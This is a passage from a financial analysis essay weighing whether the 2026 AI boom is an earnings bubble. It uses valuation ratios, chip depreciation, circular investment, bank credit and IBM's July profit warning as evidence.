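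Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research had already made a fuller case. In May 2026 the firm called AI "primarily an earnings bubble rather than a valuation bubble". It was sure the bubble would burst, but its indicators of AI demand gave no sign that this would happen soon. *The Earnings Bubble Risk*, by Berezin's colleague Pramanik, explains why an earnings bubble could harm the economy more than a valuation bubble. Companies respond to high profits by building, so a reversal would leave them with too much capacity and little reason to invest, while falling share prices would make households poorer.

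John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics reached a similar view in March. In *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said that the price-earnings ratios of large technology companies had fallen since about October 2025 to their lowest since the pandemic. By that measure, the valuation bubble had burst. The remaining bubble, which he called "quite rare", might be in earnings. He said it could end if demand for AI was weaker than companies had planned for, or if a general economic slowdown reduced AI companies' profits, which could happen even if demand for AI held up.

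Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman Sachs' chief global equity strategist, also said on 3 August that technology shares showed no sign of a valuation bubble but that "there may be an earnings bubble". Berezin, Higgins and Oppenheimer thus support Hanke's theory on earnings but not on share prices, partly because they use a different measure of valuation from his.

### How economists measure the two bubbles

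Hanke's example of a valuation bubble relies on the Shiller ratio, or CAPE, which divides the share price by average yearly earnings over the past ten years, after adjusting for inflation. The forward ratio instead divides the price by one year's forecast earnings. According to Lichtenberg, the S&P 500's forward ratio was about 22 in July, below the level of 25 or more that investors usually associate with a bubble.

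The two can differ, as with a hypothetical company whose shares cost $220. It earned $6 a share a year for eight years, then $9 in each of the last two, and analysts forecast $10 for next year.

Forward ratio: 220 / 10 = 22

Shiller ratio: 220 / 6.6 ≈ 33

If earnings then return to $6, anyone who bought at $220 has paid almost 37 times what the company normally earns. The forward ratio looked safe because it divided the price by earnings that the boom had raised. But if the company has found a lasting way to earn $10, the forward ratio is the better guide, and the Shiller ratio makes the shares look too expensive. Neither ratio shows whether the higher earnings will last.

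Hanke may be counting one bubble twice. When earnings rise quickly and share prices rise with them, the Shiller ratio goes up even if investors pay no more than before for each dollar of current profit. A high Shiller ratio is evidence of a separate valuation bubble only if prices are also high compared with earnings that can last.

Some economists have tried to estimate what lasting earnings would be. Lichtenberg's *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) reports that Goldman's strategists put S&P 500 earnings 25 percent above trend because of the AI investment boom. With earnings at trend, July's forward ratio of 22 would be 27.5 (22 × 1.25), which is above the usual danger level. The economist Lars Christensen makes a much larger adjustment in The Market Monetarist's *The Fed's job is nominal stability* (2026). On 20 November the S&P 500 traded at 23.4 times the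 past year's earnings, but those earnings were about 70 percent above their average share of the economy since 1947. With earnings at that average, the ratio would be 39.8.

Christensen's adjustment probably goes too far. As he acknowledges, the largest companies in the index earn much of their profit abroad, so comparing their earnings with American output makes those earnings look more unusual than they are. He also points out that earnings could return to a normal share of the economy without falling, by growing more slowly than the economy for years.

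Analysts' forecasts may also be too high. *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports calculations by Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management. Since 1985 analysts have predicted average yearly earnings growth of about 13 percent for S&P 500 companies, but the companies have achieved about 7 percent. In June 2026 their long-term growth forecast was 20.2 percent, higher than at the peak in 2000.

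The table compares this forecast and Christensen's ratio with figures from two other sources. Citi (2026) gives forward ratios for the technology sector. CEPR's *AI Bubble Monitor* (2026), from a Washington think tank, tracks the average price-earnings ratio of large AI companies.

| Measure | AI boom | Dot-com bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Forward ratio, S&P 500 technology sector (Citi) | about 38 on average | near 62 at the peak |
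| Average ratio of large AI companies (CEPR) | 37.2 on 19 June 2026 | 43.8 at the peak |
| S&P 500 ratio with earnings at their usual share of GDP (Christensen) | 43.9 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27 at the peak |
| Forecast long-term earnings growth (Lamont) | 20.2% | 18.6% |

The year 2026 looks safer than 2000 by the first two measures, which take earnings or forecasts as given, but worse by the last two, which are checks on the earnings themselves. An earnings bubble would produce this pattern, but so would a technology that had permanently raised profits.

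Share prices fell sharply in the autumn, and the measures moved further apart. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) reported on 20 November that forward ratios were well down, especially for the seven largest technology companies, while the Shiller ratio was still very high. If Berezin is right that analysts cut their forecasts only after share prices have dropped, a falling forward ratio offers little reassurance, because a share looks cheap when its new, lower price is compared with an old forecast.

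Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, might be an example. Its shares lost 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November, although it reported strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). But investors had other reasons to sell, including a scandal involving its chief executive and a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation of its accounting.

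### Earlier earnings bubbles

Berezin's historical examples of unsustainably high profits come from banks before 2008, companies that gained from working at home during the pandemic, and cyclical industries such as natural resources, airlines and semiconductors.

A bank earns fees and interest as soon as it makes a loan, but it may not learn for years that the borrower cannot repay. Before 2008, banks reported profits on mortgages whose losses came later, so their shares looked cheap relative to earnings that were partly illusory. The pandemic companies had real customers and profits, but they and their investors mistook a burst of demand for a permanent rate of growth. Many customers had only bought early what they would otherwise have bought over the following years.

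Commodity producers and chip makers have a different problem. A shortage raises prices and profits, so every producer expands. New mines and factories take years to build, and many open at about the same time, when demand may already have slowed. Prices then fall, and profits fall much further because the cost of the factories does not change. The Manley Macro Memo (2026) counts eleven falls of at least 30 percent in the main index of semiconductor shares since 1994, with a median of roughly 40 percent. It estimates that another median fall would by itself take 8 percent off the S&P 500. Memory makers' profits in 2026 fit this pattern closely, because they came from the same shortage that raised server prices for IBM's customers.

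Experienced investors know about these cycles and often pay low multiples for cyclical companies when profits peak. Christensen's figures show that the whole market was priced similarly in the late 1940s, when S&P 500 earnings were as large relative to the economy as in 2026 but the price-earnings ratio was very low. In 2026 the ratio was above average. Haver Analytics' *Never Have Investors Paid So Much for So Little Corporate Output* (2026) likewise observes that investors were paying high multiples for profits that already depended on historically wide margins. They apparently did not regard those profits as a cyclical peak.

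### How capital spending raises total profit

The most specific reason to expect AI profits to fall lies in how companies account for equipment. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years, and the supplier's margin is 60 percent. The supplier books $60 billion of profit at once. The buyer spreads the cost over the chips' life and charges $20 billion a year against its own profit. Their joint profit in the first year is

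60 − 20 = +$40 billion.

In each of the next four years it is −$20 billion, unless the chips earn revenue. The five years add up to −$40 billion, a loss equal to what the supplier spent making the chips. The accounting puts the gain in the first year and the cost in the later ones, without creating any wealth.

Buyers keep purchasing chips after the first year, so the next table compares a single purchase with two kinds of repeated buying, on the same assumption that the chips earn nothing.

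| Joint profit, $ billion | One purchase | $100 billion every year | Purchases growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Year 2 | −20 | +20 | +40 |
| Year 3 | −20 | 0 | +40 |
| Year 4 | −20 | −20 | +40 |
| Year 5 | −20 | −40 | +40 |

If the buyer spends the same amount each year, the joint gain falls, because the supplier's profit stays at $60 billion while the yearly charge for past purchases climbs to $100 billion. Purchases have to grow by half every year to hold the joint gain at $40 billion. A slowdown in the growth of capital spending can therefore reduce total profit, even if nobody cancels an order.

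Actual spending has grown faster than that. In June David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management cited estimates that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 78 percent in 2026, from $416 billion to $739 billion, Lichtenberg reported. By the autumn the companies' plans came to almost the same total, $740 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. A further 50 percent increase in 2027 would bring the total to $1.1 trillion.

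Goldman estimates that AI capital spending produced about half of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in November. In Hussman Funds' *The Free Money Bubble* (2026), the investor John Hussman argues that the money going into AI has no clear link to reliable future cash flows "except the cash flows generated by the spending itself".

The example leaves out that the buyer purchases the chips to sell computing. The two companies together break even if the chips earn $40 billion over their life, after electricity and other running costs. The buyer alone needs $100 billion to break even. If AI services bring in that much, the early profits were real, and the later charges are an ordinary cost of a growing business.

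American tax law has encouraged the spending. Wellington Shields (2026), a brokerage, dates the start of the earnings surge to the tax act of July 2025, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. The deduction mainly postpones tax, so it raises cash flow more than reported profit. It probably raises profit mainly by bringing suppliers extra orders.

### How long AI chips last

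The yearly charge in the example depends on the assumption that the chips last five years. For $100 billion of chips, the alternatives are:

| Assumed life | Yearly charge |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion |

A company that assumes the servers will last six years reports $16.7 billion more profit in each of the first three years than one that assumes three. Managers choose the lifetime within accounting rules, and large companies have made different choices. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

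Critics of long lifetimes argue that chip makers release much better models every year or so, and that a working chip may no longer earn enough to justify its place in a data centre. Defenders reply that old chips can still handle less demanding work, and that customers will rent almost anything during a shortage. The outcome may depend on electricity, because an owner who cannot get more power for a data centre has a strong reason to replace old chips early with ones that do more work per unit of electricity.

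Depreciation also starts only when equipment is ready for use. Until then, the cost stays on the balance sheet as "construction in progress". The short-seller Jim Chanos argues that this item hides a large amount of future depreciation, according to Pod Street Week (2026), a newsletter that summarises investment podcasts. In the example, a buyer whose data centre was unfinished would record no depreciation in the first year, and joint profit would be $60 billion instead of $40 billion. This is normal accounting, and companies disclose the amount in their reports, but one-year profit forecasts can easily miss the later depreciation.

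### Circular investment

Some suppliers finance their customers' purchases. Suppose the chip maker in the example invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit, and owns shares that it bought for $10 billion. If the AI company succeeds, the chip maker has made a sale and a good investment. If the AI company fails, the shares are worthless, and the chip maker has lost $4 billion on a deal it first reported as a $6 billion profit.

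In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips, in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Suppliers have long financed their customers. Because OpenAI also has revenue and other investors, nobody can trace Nvidia's $30 billion to particular chip orders. But if investors lost confidence in OpenAI, Nvidia could lose a buyer and part of the value of its investment at the same time.

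Stakes in AI companies can also raise their owners' profits without being sold, because accounting rules generally require owners to count increases in the value of such holdings as profit. Berman (2026), in *Earnings driving U.S. equity market to new highs*, reports that earnings per share for the American market rose 24 percent, from $80.67 in the first quarter to $100.43 in the second, and that Amazon and Alphabet were the main contributors. Berman offers this as proof that real earnings were driving share prices. However, both companies own large stakes in Anthropic, so part of the increase may have come from the rising price of AI companies. In that case, high valuations were producing some of the earnings that seemed to justify them. Berman does not separate these gains from profits from the two companies' ordinary businesses.

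### Whether bank lending feeds both bubbles

Hanke attributes the two bubbles to money that, he told Lichtenberg, came from private banks and not from the Federal Reserve. Lichtenberg then asked whether record bank profits were evidence that credit was raising both share prices and the earnings used to justify them. Hanke answered that markets were "getting mugged by reality", so the detailed version of the argument is largely Lichtenberg's.

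Banks create money when they lend. If a bank lends $100 million to a company building a data centre, it adds $100 million to the builder's account without taking it from a saver's. The bank records the loan as an asset and the new deposit as a liability. The builder pays a chip supplier, whose revenue rises, and the supplier's employees or shareholders may use some of the money to buy shares. New lending can therefore raise both earnings and share prices. When the builder repays the loan, the money it created disappears.

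Banks can do this only while they have enough capital to absorb losses and enough borrowers who can repay. The Federal Reserve also sets short-term interest rates, which influence how many people want to borrow. Hanke therefore overstates the difference between the Federal Reserve and private banks.

An earnings bubble also does not require new bank money. If Microsoft pays for chips from its own cash, or Meta sells bonds to a pension fund and spends the proceeds, existing deposits move from one account to another. The supplier books the same profit as it would if a bank loan had funded the purchase.

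Bank lending figures give Hanke some support. In early 2026 Haver Analytics said American bank credit was growing solidly, helped by loans to non-bank financial companies. Such loans made up 10.3 percent of credit at large banks in February, but only 3.2 percent at small banks. Haver's commentator suspected that large banks were using them to take part indirectly in private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. Some of those funds finance data centres, but the lending totals do not show how much of the money went to AI.

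Record bank profits are weaker evidence. JPMorgan earned $21.2 billion in the second quarter, the most any American bank had ever earned in a quarter. At Goldman, which is mainly a trading and investment bank, profit for common shareholders rose 84 percent to $6.4 billion and revenue rose 39 percent to $20.34 billion. Trading and fees almost certainly provided most of the revenue increase of about $5.7 billion. Goldman's net interest income, the difference between the interest it receives and pays, had been only about $3 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so it would have had to almost triple to explain the increase.

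JPMorgan is harder to judge because it is a very large lender as well as a leading trader and adviser, and its total profit combines these businesses. In late May its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had described a boom in deals, with mergers heading for their best year in recent memory and "huge" share offerings. In June SpaceX made what was then the largest share offering in history. Banks earn large fees from such deals, and companies make more of them when share prices are high, so the banks' record profits may have been a result of high share prices more than a cause of them. Investors already doubted how long those profits would last. Allianz's *US large banks* found that bank shares had done worse than the S&P 500 despite record earnings in the first quarter.

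A forecast from the same school of economics was also badly wrong. In April 2025 a commentary in Fortune (2025) used the quantity theory of money, which links national income to the money supply, to predict that S&P 500 earnings would not grow that year. Wellington Shields puts the actual increase at 17.6 percent. The money supply was not a reliable guide to profits in the middle of the AI boom, though one failed forecast does not refute the theory.

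Christensen and Dimon blame government borrowing instead. Christensen notes that the federal deficit has stayed around 6 percent of GDP without a war or recession to justify it. The government's spending becomes companies' revenue quickly, while wages and other costs follow more slowly, and profit margins widen. A standard identity from national accounts puts this explanation and the capital-spending one in the same sum:

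company profits after tax = net investment + government deficit + dividends − household saving − current account deficit

Because bank lending is not an item in this sum, it affects profits only by allowing someone to invest more or save less. Of the other two candidates, the deficit can better explain why profits have been high for years. But it has been roughly steady, so it cannot easily explain why profits suddenly grew faster in 2026. Capital spending can explain that, because it rose by more than $300 billion in the year.

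A fall in AI spending would leave in place the profits that come from government deficits, while budget cuts could reduce profits even at companies that have nothing to do with AI. Higher interest rates are less certain to deflate a bubble than Hanke's account might suggest. Saadaoui (2026), in *When Does Monetary Tightening Deflate a Stock-Market Bubble?*, describes research with William Ginn and Evangelos Salachas on American data from 1997 to 2023. They found that an unexpected tightening raised or lowered speculative share prices depending on the level of inflation. When inflation is low, early action can support prices by reassuring investors that the central bank will avoid a worse problem later.

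### The case against a bubble

The companies at the centre of the AI boom make profits from paying customers, unlike many of the internet companies that collapsed after 2000. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had large, profitable businesses before they began to spend heavily on AI, and could keep operating if some of that investment failed.

Growing profits have also driven the rise in share prices. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst who covers chip companies, said on a podcast summarised by Pod Street Week that the year's gains came from higher earnings, not higher multiples, and that electricity was the only real limit on growth. Someone who believes in an earnings bubble can accept this and still doubt that the earnings will last. But the argument rules out an ordinary mania, in which investors pay more each month for the same profits. Sceptics then have to show that particular profits are temporary,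 which is harder.

Demand for AI has grown too. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and Nvidia still reported more demand than it could easily meet. Profits also grew outside technology. Rogelberg cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of profit growth of about 18 percent for the seven largest technology companies and 11 percent for the rest of the S&P 500. Some of those other companies sell equipment or power to data centres, but 11 percent growth across nearly 500 companies is hard to attribute to AI alone.

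Citi adds that American households hold a large share of their wealth in cash and similar assets, whereas they had moved heavily into technology shares before the dot-com crash and into houses before the housing crash. Households with savings have less need to sell when prices fall. *Is the AI Bubble Bursting?* (Newman, 2026) compares the autumn's losses with the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, had fallen 18 percent from its peak by 20 November, compared with 78 percent after 2000. The comparison is early because the November figure covers only six weeks, while the dot-com crash lasted more than two years.

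Cash flow was once the best part of the case, but it has weakened. In August Oppenheimer said that capital spending was eroding the large technology companies' cash flow and making them rely more on borrowing and selling shares. In October *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta had turned negative. Both companies were still profitable because most of their spending on equipment had not yet been deducted from profit. Defenders can no longer point to cash flow as proof that the investment is paying for itself, though they can reasonably argue that companies should spend more than they take in when they see a rare opportunity.

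The four companies planned to spend $740 billion in 2026. If that money buys assets with an average life of six years, it will add about $123 billion a year to their costs, before electricity and staff. Spending in 2027 will add more. OpenAI's revenue covers only part of these costs, although the four also earn money from AI through other cloud customers, advertising and their own software.

The price of AI may fall as well. Dean Baker, who writes CEPR's monitor, argues that Chinese models are similar in quality to American ones for most purposes and cost a fifth or a tenth as much. He says competition could pass most of AI's benefits to its users, which could leave the shareholders who paid for it disappointed even if the technology succeeds. He compares this with the internet, which became enormously useful while the companies that provide connections earned only a small part of its value.

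OpenAI's latest revenue figure, $50 billion, was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter, after customers responded weakly to its latest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The lack of growth could mean that OpenAI's customers had moved to competitors such as Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in a November share offering. But if revenue stopped growing across the industry while the yearly charges for chips kept rising, the profits that now make forward ratios look moderate would start to shrink.

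## Whether IBM's fall is evidence of an earnings bubble

Lichtenberg linked IBM's fall to the theory of an earnings bubble, but he did not set out the argument step by step. It amounts to this:

1. Profits from the AI boom are temporarily high, because they depend on heavy capital spending, circular investment and easy bank credit.
2. Forward price-earnings ratios cannot reveal the problem, because they divide share prices by those same high profits.
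3. IBM's results were only slightly disappointing, yet its shares lost a quarter of their value.
4. The best explanation for such a large fall is that investors had stopped believing in profit growth.

He concluded that IBM's fall may be the first visible crack in the earnings behind the boom.

The first two steps come from Hanke and Berezin, and neither man applied them to IBM in any detail. Hanke told Lichtenberg only that IBM's fall fitted a large macroeconomic theme. Berezin made his argument in May, weeks before the warning, and it concerned the AI trade as a whole. Lichtenberg added the fourth step and the conclusion himself. He stated the conclusion cautiously and said the rest of the earnings season would begin to show whether IBM was an isolated case.

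The fourth step is the weakest. AI consulting probably provides only a small share of IBM's profit, so IBM had few AI profits to lose. Most of the fall also came from a lower price-earnings ratio, not from lower earnings forecasts. Lichtenberg could fairly reply that a lower ratio reflects a loss of faith in future profits, but investors can lose faith in IBM's growth without doubting Nvidia's.

He also notes that IBM's shares fell further in a day than Enron's did when the Securities and Exchange Commission opened its inquiry into Enron's accounts. This compares only the size of the falls. Enron had reported false profits, and there is no sign of that in IBM's accounts.

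### Why analysts cut their forecasts after the fall

Berezin had said that analysts are poor at predicting the end of an earnings bubble because share prices start to fall before profit forecasts do. BofA and UBS lowered their forecasts for IBM only after the shares had dropped, and Lichtenberg treats this as the same delay and as further support for the bubble argument.

After almost any profit warning, the share price falls before analysts cut their forecasts. An investor can sell within seconds of reading the warning, while an analyst has to rework a forecast and publish a note. This order of events would have been the same with or without a bubble, so it is not evidence for one.

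Berezin was describing share prices that fall before companies report any trouble. IBM's slide in June fits that description better, but the shares had regained about half the loss by 13 July, and the slide had other likely causes.

UBS is also an odd example of an analyst surprised by events, because it already thought the shares were too expensive. By the end of July, analysts had reversed about half of their small cut to IBM's 2026 earnings forecast. If a bubble in IBM's earnings had burst, analysts would have had to make much larger cuts, probably in more than one round.

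### The case that IBM lost sales to the AI boom

Krishna said IBM's customers had spent their money on servers, storage and memory. The companies that sell this equipment are among those whose profits Hanke and Berezin consider too high to last. If Krishna is right, IBM lost sales because demand for those companies' products was strong, which is close to the opposite of what Lichtenberg inferred.

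Many analysts read the warning this way. In Dow Jones' *What IBM's Bad Quarter Means for Tech Stocks*, JoAnne Feeney, a portfolio manager at Advisors Capital Management, said that investors had begun to doubt how long AI spending would last, and that IBM's report helped show that shortages remained. In Dow Jones' *What IBM's Profit Warning Means*, James Friedman of Susquehanna said that big companies have "a finite amount of dollars" for technology and think it cheaper to buy hardware today than tomorrow. The analysts Sataua interviewed also talked about budgets and delayed purchases, and none she quotes suggested that IBM's earnings were unreal.

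IBM's shortfall is too small to be much evidence about the AI boom, though. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026, or $185 billion a quarter. IBM's whole shortfall of $0.7 billion is 0.4 percent of that quarterly spending. Even if all of it went to AI suppliers, it barely changed their sales. IBM's warning is mainly evidence of how banks and other ordinary businesses behave when hardware prices jump.

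Limited budgets also give the pessimists some support. In the Financial Times opinion article *IBM's profit warning shows tech valuations are all in the timing*, Foley reads the warning as a sign that technology budgets "may be ample, but they are finite". The subheading adds that AI revenue may grow more slowly than the big cloud companies have planned. CCS Insight's *IBM’s 25% Share-Price Fall Is a Warning, But Not Yet a Verdict* likewise concludes that, in the near term, AI is displacing other spending more than it is increasing the total.

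A hypothetical company has a technology budget of $100 million, which grows by 10 percent a year. It spends $10 million of that budget on AI at first and doubles its AI spending every year.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| AI | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Everything else | 90 | 90 | 81 | 53 | −14 |

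If a company keeps doubling its AI spending, growth in its budget covers the added cost for a year. Then the company has to cut other things, and by the fifth year it can't keep doubling. Supplier forecasts that assumed it would continue would be wrong, even though every earlier sale was real.

Some companies were already limiting their AI spending in July. UBS analyst Taylor McGinnis said they were capping employees' use of AI and moving to cheaper models, Axios reported. These limits are much more direct evidence about AI companies' future earnings than a delayed mainframe contract is.

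### Purchases borrowed from later quarters

Strong hardware sales in June could be misleading. *What does a mainframe company’s crash have to do with the AI*, an August 2026 paper from the investment research firm Kailash Concepts, calls the June purchases "borrowed demand". Its argument is the best reply to the view that IBM's loss proves the AI boom is healthy.

Suppose businesses normally buy $100 million of servers from a supplier each quarter. In June they bring forward $20 million of purchases to avoid a price rise:

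| $ million | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rush | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With the rush | 120 | 80 | 100 |

The supplier's sales fall by a third between the second and third quarters, although customers need as many servers as before. An investor who assumed that every quarter would match the second would expect annual sales of $480 million instead of $400 million. Higher prices make the mistake worse, because the supplier's profit rises faster than its sales.

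Some orders in a shortage may not reflect any need. A buyer who wants 100 servers may order 100 from each of two suppliers and cancel the slower order. Kailash Concepts notes that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the leading memory makers, had started asking buyers to identify the final customer to catch duplicate orders and stockpiling. It adds that duplicate orders for chips in 2021 preceded a collapse in 2022, when customers had too much stock.

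This evidence is weaker than Kailash Concepts suggests. The reports about the memory makers' checks date from January, so they are not evidence of what IBM's customers did in June. The checks should also have removed some false orders. Kailash also treats contracts that set the final price after delivery as a sign that sellers distrust their customers, but a seller who expects prices to rise would want such a contract with any customer. Kailash's sister company manages portfolios that favour cheaper shares, so both firms benefit if investors come to distrust the AI boom.

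The paper's claim that AI hardware is taking money from the rest of the technology industry should also be treated with caution. It cites forecasts by Gartner, the technology research firm, that total technology spending would grow 10.8 percent in 2026 and server spending 36.9 percent. But the same forecasts show software spending growing 14.7 percent, so software's share of the total would rise, even though Gartner had first expected faster growth.

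Demand borrowed from later months is still a plausible explanation for June, because Krishna said customers were buying ahead of price increases. This explanation best fits the ordinary servers, storage and memory that IBM's customers buy. Most of the demand for Nvidia's AI chips comes from cloud companies and AI developers, whose plans do not depend on whether IBM's customers bought hardware early.

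### Share prices on 14 July

If investors had taken IBM's warning as a reason to doubt AI earnings, they would likely have sold the makers of chips, memory and servers, which earn the most from AI. If they had seen it as a sign that budgets were shifting toward hardware, they would likely have sold software and services companies and kept or bought the hardware makers. The closing prices mostly fit the second pattern. The prices come from Dow Jones, AP's *US stocks rise after data shows slowing inflation, even as IBM plunges* (2026) and The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 14* (2026), except Dell's, which comes from Barchart's *IBM Stock Suffered an Ugly Earnings Sell-Off*.

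| Group | Change on 14 July |
|---|---|
| Indexes | S&P 500 +0.4%, Nasdaq +0.9%, Dow Jones less than +0.1% |
| Business software | ServiceNow −5.8%, Workday −3.5%, SAP −3.2%, Salesforce −2.1% |
| IT services | DXC −5.7%, Accenture −2.9% |
| Processors | Intel +4.7%, Nvidia +4.1%, AMD +2.6% |
| Memory | Sandisk +5.0%, Micron +4.9% |
| Servers | Dell +7.1% |

Some software companies rose. Varghese and Singh of Reuters reported that a fund tracking the industry was down more than 4 percent in early trading but up 1.4 percent by mid-afternoon. Cybersecurity companies probably account for much of that change. CrowdStrike rose about 11 percent after Krishna wrote that security concerns had distracted customers. Investors seem to have judged software companies by whether customers would still buy their products when money was short.

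Investors also became less worried about IBM's competitors as the day went on. Accenture was down 8.5 percent before the market opened, according to IANS's *IBM shares plunge 23 pc in pre-market* (2026), but recovered two-thirds of that loss by the close, while IBM recovered none of its own. Rishi Jaluria of RBC Capital Markets told Barron's that IBM is not much of a guide to the market, because few companies sell a similar combination of mainframe hardware and software.

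The rise in hardware shares is less informative than it looks. AP reports that inflation for June came in at 3.5 percent, when economists had expected 3.9 percent. Traders cut their estimate of the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that month from nearly 42 percent to under 17 percent, which helped shares generally. Chip makers were also recovering from a bad Monday. Over the two days together, the changes were

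Micron: 0.956 × 1.049 ≈ 1.003, a gain of 0.3 percent

Nvidia: 0.965 × 1.041 ≈ 1.005, a gain of 0.5 percent

S&P 500: 0.992 × 1.004 ≈ 0.996, a loss of 0.4 percent.

Anyone who bought Micron or Nvidia on the previous Friday had therefore gained almost nothing by Tuesday's close. There were company-specific reasons for other shares to rise. SK Hynix was up 24 percent in the afternoon, but Barclays had just recommended it and it had recently listed in the United States, according to Dow Jones' *IBM, Goldman Sachs, SK Hynix, Micron, Crowdstrike, Biogen, and More Stocks*. The wider market was not strong either. Open Fieldbook (2026), in *IBM's worst session since 1968*, counted 296 falling shares in the S&P 500 and 204 rising ones.

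The gains did not last. Semiconductor shares fell 4.3 percent on Thursday 16 July, according to CommBank's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026). Newsday reported that Sandisk lost 29 percent over the week, despite gaining 5 percent on Tuesday. Investors were plainly nervous about AI hardware that week, but they already were on Monday, before IBM's letter.

Share prices on Tuesday 14 July are evidence against the claim that IBM's warning made investors doubt AI earnings, because investors bid up the shares that such doubts would have hurt most. But the prices don't show whether those investors were right. If customers bought in June what they would otherwise have bought in later quarters, buying hardware shares that Tuesday was the kind of mistake that an earnings bubble encourages.

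### Hardware and software sales after the June rush

Lichtenberg expected the rest of the earnings season to help, but most companies still to report in July were giving results for the quarter that ended in June. A rush to buy hardware would make those results strong whether the demand was lasting or borrowed. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies told MarketWatch that excellent results from Intel and Texas Instruments the following week, and a duller reception for SAP and ServiceNow, would support his preference for chip shares. The same outcome would have supported the borrowed-demand view equally well.

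Storage sales were strong that quarter. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), of the research firm IDC, put the world market for external storage systems at $10.3 billion, 33.6 percent more than a year earlier. Revenue rose 42.5 percent at Dell, 35.7 percent at NetApp, 50 percent at Everpure and 31.9 percent at HPE. These figures support Krishna's account, because IBM's competitors also sold much more of the equipment he said customers wanted. But they include price increases and cover three months, so they cannot show how much customers bought in the last weeks of June.

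If the borrowed-demand argument is right, hardware sales should have fallen after June. IBM's sales of Power servers and storage held steady in the third quarter, but the unfilled orders from June were large enough to hide a sizeable drop in new orders.

Dell had a much longer queue. Barchart reports that it ended its quarter in the spring with $51.3 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers, having delivered $16.1 billion during the quarter. At that pace the existing orders would last

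51.3 / 16.1 ≈ 3.2 quarters,

or until early 2027. If customers had stopped ordering AI servers altogether in July, Dell could have kept up its deliveries for the rest of 2026. Revenue is therefore a slow guide to whether demand faded, and new orders and cancellations are better ones.

Dell's May forecast implied lower sales in the second half of its financial year, which ends in early 2027. Dell expected revenue of about $167 billion for the year, including $43.8 billion already earned in the first quarter and about $44.5 billion in the second. That leaves about $78.7 billion for the second half, 11 percent less than for the first. Dell may only have been cautious, as companies often are in forecasts. But its management did not promise that the pace of early 2026 would continue, and investors who assumed it would were relying on their own judgement.

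The big cloud companies, which are the largest buyers of AI hardware, kept spending. Their spending plans for 2026 were as high in the autumn as in June, and Nvidia raised its revenue forecast in November. This is good evidence that AI chip sales did not collapse after the June rush. It is little evidence about the smaller purchases by ordinary businesses, which are more likely to have been brought forward from later months.

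The rebound in IBM's transaction processing revenue suggests that the squeeze on software spending eased, which fits Dhir's view that the shift in budgets was nearing its limits. But some of IBM's growth came from contracts left over from June, so the rebound does not prove that customers of other software companies had more money to spend. New contracts at ServiceNow, SAP and Salesforce over the same months would be a better test, since none of these companies depends on mainframe sales.

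Services companies were in trouble before the June rush. Accenture cut its revenue growth forecast in mid-June and described weaker demand, and an index of Indian technology companies fell more than 6 percent on 19 June, according to IANS's *Nifty IT tumbles over 6 pc as Accenture guidance cut rattles sector* (2026). Accenture's quarter had ended in May, so the last weeks of June cannot explain its results. Consulting budgets had probably been tightening for longer than Krishna's letter suggests.

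IBM's share price fall in July does not look like an early warning of the heavy fall in AI shares that autumn, because the two had little in common. In November investors worried about OpenAI's flat revenue and Nvidia's accounting, while IBM's problem in July was that customers had bought too much of other companies' hardware. IBM's business was also recovering by October. If its July results had been the start of a general fall in AI profits, its business should have been getting worse as the AI sell-off began.

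### The software sell-off of early 2026

Lichtenberg also says IBM's warning appeared to confirm the "SaaSpocalypse", a nickname for the fall in software shares earlier in the year. SaaS stands for software as a service, which customers rent by subscription. Jacobides and Puntoni (2026), writing in Fortune, describe the fear behind the fall, which was that AI would destroy the business model that had made company software so profitable. The S&P software index fell about 20 percent in February.

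The sell-off started before software companies' profits had suffered. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) found that a leading software fund had fallen 32 percent while the industry's earnings grew 17 percent. Together, those figures imply that investors were paying about 42 percent less for each dollar of earnings (0.68 / 1.17 ≈ 0.58). The estimate is rough because the two changes may cover different periods.

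Investors can consistently believe that cloud companies will earn poor returns on AI and that AI will harm software companies. If competition makes AI very cheap, customers could replace their software with it while the companies that built the data centres earn little. Fortune (2026) reported on 4 February, however, that a team at Bank of America had called the market's reaction "internally inconsistent", because the fall in software shares was also pulling down the shares of AI chip makers. Dubach similarly objects that investors were marking down cloud companies because their returns on AI were poor, and software companies because AI was so successful.

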